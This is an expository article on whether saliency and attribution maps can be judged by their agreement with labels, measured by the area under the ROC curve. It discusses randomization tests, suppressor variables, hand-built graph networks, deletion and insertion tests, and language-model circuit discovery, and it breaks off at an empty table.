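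*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from common saliency methods on an image network with the output of an edge detector, and some looked strikingly similar. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network.

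Some of a map's agreement with human labels can come from the method's formula. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has a brightness of 0 and therefore a score of 0, while the digit's pixels have nonzero scores unless their gradients are zero. Taking absolute values then puts every digit pixel above the background, so the area under the ROC curve for a label that marks the digit is 1, even if the network has random weights. If the signs are kept and half of the digit's scores are negative, the area is 0.5. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline behaves the same way.

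### Replacing the model's weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the model at all. The model-randomization test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compares the map with the original after each step. A variant randomizes each layer separately and leaves the others as they were. The data-randomization test compares the original network's maps with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels. The second network can only memorize its training pictures, and it reached over 95% accuracy on them but did no better than guessing on new ones.

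Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation fails because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, fails for the same reason.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

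The same control is easy to apply to an AUROC. If a method scores 0.85 with the trained network and 0.80 with random weights in every layer, most of its agreement with the labels comes from the pictures and the network's architecture rather than from what the network learned.

### What the randomization tests can't rank

Binder and colleagues noticed that these tests conflict with another kind of evidence. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although they do worse in the randomization test.

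The first of their two reasons is that noisy maps do well on the test. Researchers often compare maps by structural similarity, which measures how alike two images are based on how the pixels in corresponding patches vary together. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is about as low as it can get. A method that produced new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which improves their results in this comparison.

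The other reason is that a partly randomized network still does some of what it did before. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no layer above them can make the lake relevant. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated with the original scores, and its relevance maps barely changed. A faithful map should stay similar in that case.

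Strong signals also tend to survive. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with two groups of inputs, in which every input of the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group, and draw the weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. For groups of equal size, the chance that the weak group's contribution overtakes a positive one from the strong group is at most

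$$\frac12 - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi},$$

which is about 6% for $K = 5$. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually stay prominent in the map, whatever happens above them.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the randomization test can show whether randomizing the weights has an effect, but not which of two methods that pass is better. However, their comparison doesn't quite show that Guided Backpropagation is faithful to the model. Trained classifiers often rely on conspicuous objects, so covering those objects lowers the class score even if a method would have highlighted them for any weights.

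Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image network and takes the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The result rules out maps that are independent of the weights, but noise would also have produced low similarity.

### The argument in *Logic Traps*

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reject human annotations as a standard for faithfulness. They argue that neural networks don't necessarily reach decisions the way people do, so disagreement with an annotator doesn't show that the map is wrong.

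Their experiment used RACE, a set of reading-comprehension problems, each with a document, a question and several possible answers. They trained a model based on the language model BERT, which answered 65.7% of the problems correctly, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time, usually with a drop in confidence of less than 0.1. It kept its answer on 68.4% of the problems it had originally answered correctly.

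A person marking the relevant words would surely include some from the question. A faithful map of this model might give those words low scores, and so get a low area under the curve. The experiment shows that one can't assume the model needs what a person needs. It doesn't quite prove that a faithful map would give the question's words low scores, because the model may have used the question when it was there and found enough other evidence when it wasn't.

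Ju and colleagues concede that many saliency methods use no human annotations, so if their maps resemble what people mark, the resemblance could come from the model's own reasoning. This concession is too generous for images, where the resemblance may come from the input. Guided Backpropagation also uses no annotations, and its maps can match an object even when the model's weights are random.

However, their argument doesn't fully support their conclusion that human annotations can't be used for quantitative evaluation. They show that agreement isn't enough to establish faithfulness when nobody knows what the model relies on, but this doesn't rule out using the labels when somebody does know.

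### Planted patterns that a graph network may not use

The problem also arises in research on graphs, even though the researchers often plant the relevant structure themselves. The planted pattern determines the right answer, but a trained network may find that answer in another way. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) describe this mismatch for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

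For example, a network might have to tell graphs that contain a "house" (a square with a triangular roof, six edges in all) from graphs that don't. If no other part of any graph contains a triangle, the network only needs to detect the roof. A faithful map then gives the three roof edges positive scores and every other edge zero. Three of the six relevant edges outscore all the irrelevant edges and the other three tie with them, so the area is 0.75. As in the earlier example of the conspicuous cancer cells, the area is below 1 even though the network and the map are both perfect.

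*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, similarly cautions that it isn't always clear whether a model used the labelled structure. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces a method for explaining such networks, finds no clear solution. It evaluates its method with three tests that rest on different assumptions: one uses real graphs without known explanations, one involves removing parts of the input and retraining, and one uses artificial graphs with planted patterns.

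### Better agreement on brain tumours

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues measured both agreement with labels and faithfulness. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three brain tumours (meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour), which experienced radiologists had outlined. The researchers trained two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to classify the tumours, and explained both with Grad-CAM. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so that no patient appeared in both training and test data.

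One version had ordinary training. The other also had a term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which encourages the map to move with the picture. If someone flips a slice, its map should flip too. Write $g(x)$ for the map of slice $x$, $T_i$ for the random crop or flip applied to slice $i$, and sim for cosine similarity, which measures how closely two maps match in pattern. For each slice, the training minimizes

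$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

The numerator compares the transformed map with the map of the transformed slice. The denominator makes the same comparison for all the slices in the training batch, so the loss is small when the two maps match each other better than they match the other slices' maps. The constant $\tau$ was 0.5, and the sum of these terms had a quarter of the weight of the ordinary classification loss. The training didn't use the radiologists' outlines.

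The table shows averages over the five test groups. IROF divides the slice into 70 regions, removes them from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and measures how fast the class probability falls.

| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | higher | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
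| Insertion area | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Agreement with the outlines improved on both measures for all three kinds of tumour. In the faithfulness tests, CGC did better on insertion, ordinary training did better on deletion, and the two tied on IROF. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localization shouldn't count as a gain in faithfulness. They didn't measure AUROC, but their argument applies equally to it.

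Akter and colleagues cite work by Wallis and Buvat, who found that one can predict the kind of tumour in this dataset's slices from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible at that level. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network relies on the tumours. CGC also acts directly on the map during training, so it could plausibly concentrate the map on the tumour while the classification still depends partly on the surrounding anatomy.

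The results for pituitary tumours show how hard the faithfulness scores are to interpret. With ordinary training, the map's peak lay inside the tumour in only 7% of pituitary slices, against 25% for gliomas. Yet the pituitary maps had excellent scores for deletion area (0.07, against 0.39 for gliomas) and IROF (0.91, against 0.42), which would suggest that they correctly highlight something outside the tumour. But their insertion area was poor, at 0.43 against 0.81. Meningiomas had high areas on both tests, 0.96 for insertion and 0.69 for deletion. One would expect this pattern if the network tended to call any damaged slice a meningioma. The pituitary probability would then collapse early in deletion and recover late in insertion, regardless of the pixel order.

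The study also used only one dataset, one kind of network, one saliency method and one random seed, so the spread between test groups doesn't include the variation between training runs. The random crops could keep as little as 8% of a slice and cut off relevant anatomy. CGC was meant to make the maps more consistent under flips and crops, but Akter and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. The differences in insertion and deletion area, 0.05 each, are no larger than the spread between test groups. The results therefore leave open whether faithfulness changed, but they show that agreement can clearly improve without a clear improvement in faithfulness.

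### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests complement an AUROC because they run the model, so they can detect when a map looks plausible but the network relies on something other than what the map highlights.

For example, a picture might have ten tiles: four show a bird, one shows a photographer's stamp and five show background. The network gives the class a score of 0.9 if the stamp is visible and 0.1 if it isn't, whatever else the picture contains. A faithful map highlights only the stamp, while an outline map highlights only the bird.

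| Map | AUROC against the bird | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Outline map | 1 | at least 0.46 |

With the faithful map, the score falls to 0.1 once the first tile is black. With the outline map, it stays at 0.9 until the whole bird is gone, and the area is 0.46 even if the stamp comes next. The two measures therefore rank the maps in opposite orders.

This works only if the network responds to damaged pictures as it does to whole ones. Suppose a black tile on the bird lowers the network's score to 0.2, even with the stamp still visible. The outline map's deletion area could then be as low as 0.18, almost as good as the faithful map's 0.14, although no undamaged picture would produce this response.

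To examine how unnatural the test pictures are, Gomez and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of 100 bird pictures during both tests with its representations of 500 unmodified pictures. When 40% of a picture was black, its representation was already far from those of all the unmodified pictures. Blurring also moved the representations away, though they seemed to stay closer. A network's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary photographs.

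The choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. Ju and colleagues compared three methods for scoring words in film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output. Marg averages the output over likely substitutes for the word. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with a neutral padding symbol. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability after changing the top-scoring words, except in the last column, where padding replaced the lowest-scoring words. Higher values are better in every column.

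| Method | Delete words | Substitute likely words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues argue that such a test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are instead of faithfulness. For instance, deleting the single top-ranked word and recording the change in the model's output is the leave-one-out method.

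They recommend against using these tests to compare methods, but the results aren't arbitrary. HEDGE came last with both deletion and substitution, and on two related measures that use the area under the probability curve. Each test measures how the model responds to one kind of change, and a method that does well on several tests is more credible than one that does well only with a particular replacement.

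A comparison with random removal would also help. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) recommends reporting how much more the prediction changes when positions are selected using the map than when they are selected at random. For the brain slices, this would show whether the low deletion area for pituitary tumours comes from the maps or from how the network responds to damaged images.

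Like AUROC, deletion and insertion use only the order of the attribution scores, not their sizes. Gomez and colleagues changed the scores of one map so that it looked anything from diffuse to sharply focused, but kept their order, and the areas under both curves stayed the same. To test the sizes of the scores, they propose correlating each image region's attribution score with the change in the class score when that region disappears or reappears. For Grad-CAM, this correlation was 0.35 in deletion but −0.12 in insertion, so the sizes of its scores were an unreliable guide to the sizes of the effects. However, these correlations come from the same unnatural images that deletion and insertion use.

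### When agreement is still informative

Agreement with human labels, or plausibility, is reasonable to measure for its own sake when a tool has to communicate with people. A doctor can do little with a heatmap that highlights tissue no colleague would consider relevant, even if the heatmap is faithful. But a plausible map is dangerous when the model relies on something other than what the map highlights, because it reassures users when they need a warning. Akter and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement with labels separately from what the model relies on.

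Low agreement can also reveal a shortcut if the method is usually right. Suppose again that 70% of networks rely on the labelled region, and that the map is correct in 80% of cases for both kinds of network. A correct map of a shortcut gives a low area in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all cases, and a wrong map of a network that relies on the labelled region gives one in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. A low area therefore raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 24/38, or 63%. That justifies a closer look, as it would have for the mark planted in the corner of the tumour patches.

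Zhou and colleagues found a possible example in models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. They measured how much of the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence overlapped with the known binding site. In one model, the median overlap for the protein CTCF was above 0.5 with all five saliency methods. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all sequences had an overlap close to zero. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model might predict binding from the mix of letters without finding the site.

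Masking the top-scoring positions hardly lowered the predictions for these two proteins either. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. Another possibility is that the model uses the mix of letters in the whole sequence. In that case, no small set of positions would matter much, and even a faithful map would do badly in this test. Shuffling the letters would help to decide between these explanations, because it keeps the mix but destroys the binding site. If the model still predicted binding, it would probably be using the mix.

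Agreement with human labels can test whether a map is faithful once independent evidence shows what the model relies on. For example, a researcher might replace the bird in each picture with one of another species and keep the background, then keep the bird and replace the background. If the network's answer changes with the bird but not with the background in nearly every picture, only the top row of the table of four cases applies, and a low area under the ROC curve means that the map is wrong.

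Even with a high area, the method might outline the bird for any network. Ruling this out requires testing the method on a second network that demonstrably relies on the background, using the same pictures and labels. A faithful method should get a high area for the first network and a low one for the second, whereas a method that always outlines the bird gets the same high area for both.

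## What does the curve show when the model's relevant inputs are known?

When the labels mark the parts of an input that a model actually uses, a researcher can attribute a low area under the ROC curve to the saliency method. With human labels, a low area could also mean that the model relied on something nobody marked. The formula for the area is the same in both cases.

Researchers get such labels in two ways. They can generate artificial data, so they know which parts of each input carry information about the class. Or they can set a network's weights by hand, so they know which parts the network responds to. The first way is easier, but a trained network may not use all the informative parts, as in the house example of the previous section. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose class depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy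 using only the objects at the edge.

### A feature that cancels noise

A network can also do the opposite and use a feature that has no relation to the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two features:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

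Here $s$ is the signal that a model should recover, and $d$ is noise independent of it. The first feature is the signal plus the noise. The second is only the noise, so $s$ can't be predicted from it alone. But the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, because subtracting the second feature removes the noise from the first.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen in medicine. A physiological marker might indicate a disease perfectly, except that its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone does not help predict it. But a model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose the disease more accurately.

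To see the effect on AUROC, add a third feature, $x_3$, which is unrelated noise that the model ignores. One map uses the absolute values of the model's weights, which is what a gradient map gives for a linear model. Another, the activation pattern, uses the covariance of each feature with the model's output, so a feature scores high if it rises and falls with that output. If $s$ has a variance of 1, the scores are as follows:

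| Map | Scores of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | AUROC if only $x_1$ is relevant | AUROC if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Activation pattern | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The third column labels features by their relation to the target, and the last column labels them by whether the model uses them. The two sets of labels rank the maps in opposite orders, even though everything about the data and the model is known.

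### Tests with suppressors in images

Wilming and colleagues label features by their relation to the target. They generated images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one. The researchers produced 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They computed AUROC from the absolute values of the attribution scores, counting the pixels that contained the signal as relevant.

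Without any signal, every method scored at chance, as expected. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but the median areas under the curve for LIME and for two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at around 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution to the output, did moderately well. The activation pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Some of the weaker methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which held only signal.

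The best methods have an advantage here because they estimate how features vary with the output across the training data, which is nearly how the labels are defined. Wilming and colleagues noticed that two of these methods produced maps for single images that closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. AUROC didn't penalize this mismatch because the relevant pixels in this test were the same in every image.

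Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to tasks that no linear model can solve. They generated 64 × 64 pixel images in which the class depended on T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, and compared 16 saliency methods. The background was independent noise in one version and smoothed noise in another. Smoothing made the background pixels next to a block correlate with the noise on the block, so they could serve as suppressors. Most methods did worse with the smoothed background. When the blocks could appear anywhere, or when the class depended on the combination of their signs, a simple edge detector outperformed nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds.

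The edge detector benefits from the blocks' sharp outlines, and Clark and colleagues warn that the movable blocks stood out unusually clearly. Because a network may use only some of a block's pixels, they chose measures that are lenient about missed pixels, such as relevance mass accuracy, and didn't report AUROC, which counts a missed pixel as heavily as a false alarm.

Gjølbye and colleagues followed up in 2025 with a method meant to remove suppressors from the maps of nonlinear models. Their small example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and shared noise $d$:

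$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign, so the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$, always gives the right class. The gradients are $s_2$ for the first feature, $s_1$ for the second and $s_1 - s_2$ for the suppressor. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, their absolute values are 1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor ranks first and the AUROC against the two signal features is 0. The same is true of every input whose signals have opposite signs. Over all inputs, with both signals drawn from the same normal distribution, the mean AUROC is about 0.35, well below chance, although the classifier is perfect and the gradients are correct.

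Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model near one input with a linear function, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with that function's output across nearby training data. In the example, the suppressor's covariance with the output is proportional to $s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2)$, which is zero. The terms cancel exactly for the data as a whole, but only approximately when nearby points are given more weight. In a simulation with 2,500 points, the suppressor's score was almost zero.

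On the XAI-TRIS images, Gjølbye and colleagues compared 11 methods and baselines, using networks that were at least 90% accurate. They measured how far each map's attribution would have to move to match the blocks, and what share of it fell outside them. PatternLocal clearly did best when the class depended on the blocks' signs, and when the blocks moved over independent noise. When the blocks moved over a smoothed background, it still beat the other saliency methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. They tuned every method's settings on validation images with known answers, which isn't possible with an ordinary dataset.

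### Is it a mistake to highlight a suppressor?

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They worry that people may otherwise misread the maps. If a map shows that sex strongly influenced a diagnosis, a doctor may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex or, knowing that it isn't, that the model is unreliable, even though it is using sex correctly. Wilming and colleagues also object to judging features one at a time, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary together in real data, and changing only one creates inputs that the model would never receive.

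The opposing view is that a map should report what the model does. The labels in *WOMBAT* follow this principle, which the paper calls being "true to the model". In the medical example, if a clerk records a patient's sex wrongly, the model subtracts the wrong baseline and its diagnosis may change. A map that leaves out sex would not show that the diagnosis depends on it. Wilming and colleagues accept that measuring influence on the output can help with debugging, but consider it insufficient without the distribution of the data.

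Highlighting the suppressor is correct by the standard of faithfulness, and the gradient map's area of 1 in the table is appropriate. The labels of Wilming and colleagues instead test whether a map shows where the information about the target is, which is a reasonable goal for a study of brain scans that looks for the site of a disease. But a low area on their benchmark doesn't show that a method misreported the model. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map by keeping only the features highlighted in both. Looking at the features highlighted only in the model's map would be at least as useful, since these are the likely suppressors.

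### Fourteen networks set by hand

*WOMBAT* avoids the gap between data and model by building 14 graph neural networks, each of which detects one chemical pattern, or motif, in a molecule. In a graph neural network, every atom has a list of numbers, and in each layer the atoms send messages along their bonds and update their numbers. In these networks, a message is the product of a term for the sending atom, one for the receiving atom and one for the bond, so it is zero unless all three are of the right kind. The receiving atom adds up its messages and subtracts a fixed amount, so the network can detect, say, an atom with at least three carbon neighbours. Further layers combine these checks to detect larger patterns, and the largest motif needs seven layers.

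The researchers tested each network on molecules with the motif and on more than five million without it, including many that resembled it, and found no errors. They acknowledge that this isn't a mathematical proof, but it makes the network an unlikely cause of a low AUROC.

Every atom in an occurrence of the motif counts as relevant, and all others count as irrelevant. For each network, the researchers explained up to 10,000 molecules that contained the motif, scored each atom by summing the absolute scores of its input numbers, and averaged the AUROC over molecules. The slower methods, Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX, ran on at most 100 molecules per network.

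Each network came in two versions that differ only in the last step, the readout. If $p_i$ is the product of the final numbers for atom $i$, which is positive only when the atom has passed every check, the two readouts are

$$r_1 = \max_i\, p_i, \qquad r_2 = 1 - \prod_i \max(0,\, 1 - p_i).$$

The maximum readout, $r_1$, can be arbitrarily large. The capped readout, $r_2$, is 1 if any atom passes and 0 if none does. Both versions classify every tested molecule in the same way. But with the capped readout, the mean AUROC over the 14 networks drops to chance for two of the seven methods, while it changes little for the other five:

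| Method | Maximum readout | Capped readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The AUC for gradient maps falls from 0.972 to exactly 0.5 because the capped readout is flat once the motif is present. The computed gradient is then zero for every atom, so all the atoms tie. The one-variable example in the first section showed the same problem, which here affects a whole network. Integrated Gradients avoids it in both cases.

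The maximum readout causes a different error. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient flows back to only one occurrence. If each occurrence has three atoms and the map scores the second occurrence's atoms zero, like the irrelevant atoms, then half of the relevant atoms score above every irrelevant atom and half tie with them, so the area is 0.75. Missed occurrences probably explain much of why the lowest mean for Integrated Gradients with this readout, on Pattern 10, is only 0.870. But it is debatable whether such a map is wrong, because the second occurrence would matter only if the first were gone. Even when the rule is known, someone has to decide whether spare evidence counts as relevant, as with the human annotators who marked either enough evidence or all of it.

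GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored 0.5 on every network except the one for Pattern 12, a motif of three atoms. PGExplainer trains a second network to score bonds from the final numbers for the atoms at either end. In these networks, most atoms end up with only zeros, whether or not they belong to the motif, so the second network often can't separate relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. For GNNExplainer, the researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule with Pattern 14 and found none that worked.

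PGExplainer succeeds on Pattern 12, but it uses a shortcut that the network doesn't. The network checks for a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Nearly every carbon with the hydrogen and the double bond also has the single bond. PGExplainer learned to look only for the first two features, so it also highlights formyl anions, which lack the single bond.

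The researchers also made maps for molecules without the motif, where AUROC is undefined. They counted a map as successful if no atom's score was an outlier. Every method tested this way succeeded on every molecule except PGExplainer, which failed on one of 140,000. The test is easy to pass, since a map of zeros always succeeds.

### Why Integrated Gradients fails on one molecule in seven

With the capped readout, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. The main exception was Pattern 4, where the ranking was imperfect for 173 of 1,137 molecules (about 15%). The mean AUROC for that pattern was still 0.992, so these errors would be hard to notice from the mean alone.

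Because the weights are known, the researchers could trace the error. Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen atom with three or four carbon neighbours, and the network has a separate branch for each case. In one of the molecules that Integrated Gradients got wrong, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour that isn't part of the motif. Deleting this carbon doesn't change the network's final answer, because the other branch detects the motif instead, so the carbon is labelled irrelevant.

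Integrated Gradients multiplies all the input numbers by a factor $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. Each message is a product of three terms, so it shrinks to $\alpha^3$, and the check for four carbons gives

$$\max(0,\; 4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91, then climbs to 1. During the climb, strengthening any of the four carbons, including the one outside the motif, raises the result. The effect passes through the later layers to the output, and the outside carbon's gradient spikes near $\alpha = 0.98$. Integrated Gradients adds this spike to the outside carbon's score, which ends up higher than those of two atoms in the motif.

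*WOMBAT* counts this as an error of the method. The map is partly defensible, though, because the network did process this molecule through the branch that counts the fourth carbon, and the output drops to 0 when that carbon is only partly present. No real molecule has a partly present carbon, so the label seems the better guide to how the network treats molecules. But the case shows that "what the model used" can mean either the atoms its answer depends on or the atoms that took part in the calculation.

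### The same predictions with different maps

Another experiment separates the two meanings completely. The original network for Pattern 12 has one layer, and Integrated Gradients explains it perfectly on all 9,999 molecules. The researchers built a second network with six layers for the same motif. Its first layer adds a feature that is active for any atom with a neighbour, which is nearly every atom. The next four layers pass the useful features along unchanged, except that they multiply them by a neighbour's value of the added feature. On real molecules this multiplication never affects the decision, so both networks make identical predictions.

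On the second network, the mean AUROC of Integrated Gradients was 0.97, but only 7.6% of the maps were perfect. The extra steps let neighbouring atoms influence the output while $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, which spreads attribution over them. A molecule with three relevant atoms and 17 irrelevant ones has 51 relevant-irrelevant pairs, so an area of 0.97 means that one or two pairs are in the wrong order. This error is small for someone looking at a picture of the molecule but large for someone who wants to read off the exact motif. *WOMBAT* reports the share of perfect maps beside the mean, which shows how many maps contain such errors.

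Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients so that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. The two networks for Pattern 12 can get different attributions without breaking that guarantee, because they agree only on real molecules and differ on the scaled-down ones along the path. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a chemist who cares only about real molecules.

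PGExplainer is just as sensitive. Its area under the curve was always 1 on a two-layer version that gathers the whole check into one carbon atom. The mean area was 0.983 on a three-layer version that moves the result to that atom's neighbours, and only 5% of those maps were perfect.

### From AUROC to fidelity

Fidelity measures test an explanation by removing atoms and running the model again. Write $f(G)$ for the network's output on molecule $G$, and $S$ for the set of atoms that an explanation selects. The appendix of *WOMBAT* uses two versions:

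$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = f(G) - f(S).$$

The first measure removes the selected atoms and should be high. The second keeps only those atoms and should be low. In these networks, setting an atom's numbers to zero has the same effect as deleting it, so removing atoms doesn't create the unnatural inputs that are a problem in deletion tests on photographs.

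With the capped readout, the model outputs 1 if the motif is present and 0 if it isn't. Selecting exactly the labelled atoms gives a Fidelity⁺ of 1 − 0 = 1 and a Fidelity⁻ of 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible values. If a map's AUROC is 1, some threshold selects exactly these atoms, so the map achieves both values at that threshold.

The reverse doesn't hold. Selecting the entire molecule also gives a Fidelity⁺ of 1 and a Fidelity⁻ of 0, since removing everything destroys the motif and keeping everything preserves it. A map with the same score for every atom can therefore reach optimal fidelity with an AUROC of 0.5. To exclude such cases, one needs to prefer small selections. The appendix proves that if the motif occurs only once, no selection smaller than the labelled atoms has a Fidelity⁻ of 0. If it occurs twice without overlap, a smaller selection can reach both optimal values, because one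 whole motif plus a single atom of the other is enough.

The theorem about AUROC shows only that a suitable threshold exists. The researchers don't consider an AUROC of 1 enough to call a method perfect, because finding that threshold requires labels and AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

### A baseline that gives the answer away

The hand-set image networks of Zhang and colleagues show how much a method's settings matter. The pictures had a uniform dark grey background, with a value of 20 in each colour channel, which is barely distinguishable from black. Integrated Gradients failed their test when it started from a black image, with a value of 0, and passed when it started from the background colour. Occlusion had the same results with these two colours.

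Part of the success is built in because, as with the digit on a black background, pixels that match the baseline score exactly zero whatever the network does. The result shows that a wrong baseline can spoil a map, but it is weaker evidence that the method correctly identifies the inputs the network uses when the baseline is right. *WOMBAT* is stricter in this respect, because the atoms outside the motif also differ from its empty baseline.

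Zhang and colleagues also used their networks to check the deletion and insertion tests. They added channels that respond erratically to any colour the network wasn't designed for, as a trained network might. They compared each test's ranking of saliency methods with the ranking from the known labels. Without the erratic channels, the rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. With them, it fell to 0.47 for deletion and almost zero (0.02) for insertion.

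### Circuits in language models

Researchers also draw ROC curves for scores given to the connections inside a model. A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out a task. In a language model, the parts are mostly attention heads, which move information between words, and the layers between them. If people have worked out a circuit by hand, its connections can serve as labels, and the scores a method gives to connections replace the saliency map.

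Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced the algorithm ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the model's output, replacing the signal at each connection with the one that an altered prompt produces. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Higher thresholds leave smaller circuits, so varying the threshold gives a series of true and false positive rates. Each threshold needs a new run, and a connection can be kept at a high threshold but removed at a lower one. The area under such a curve therefore isn't exactly the probability that a random connection in the circuit outscores a random one outside it.

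The labels are less certain than *WOMBAT*'s, because people inferred them from experiments on a trained model. *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describes a well-known circuit that lets the small language model GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper tests whether the circuit is complete and reports remaining gaps.

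Missing labels can lower the AUROC much less than superfluous ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections, of which people have labelled 20 as the circuit. If the model also uses ten others, a perfect method ranks all 30 at the top in no particular order. Its AUROC is still about 0.995, because those ten are a small share of the 980 unlabelled connections, even though a third of its top 30 count as false positives. If instead the model uses only 15 of the 20 labelled connections and no others, a perfect method gives the other five a score of zero, the same as every unlabelled connection, and its AUROC falls to 0.875.

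The choice of thresholds also matters because circuits are small. A researcher might measure each method at only ten levels of sparsity, keeping the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the connections, and join the points with straight lines. Suppose method A ranks 19 of the 20 circuit connections first and the last one 150th, while method B ranks 80 wrong connections first and all 20 correct ones next.

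| Method | Area from ten levels | Area from all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
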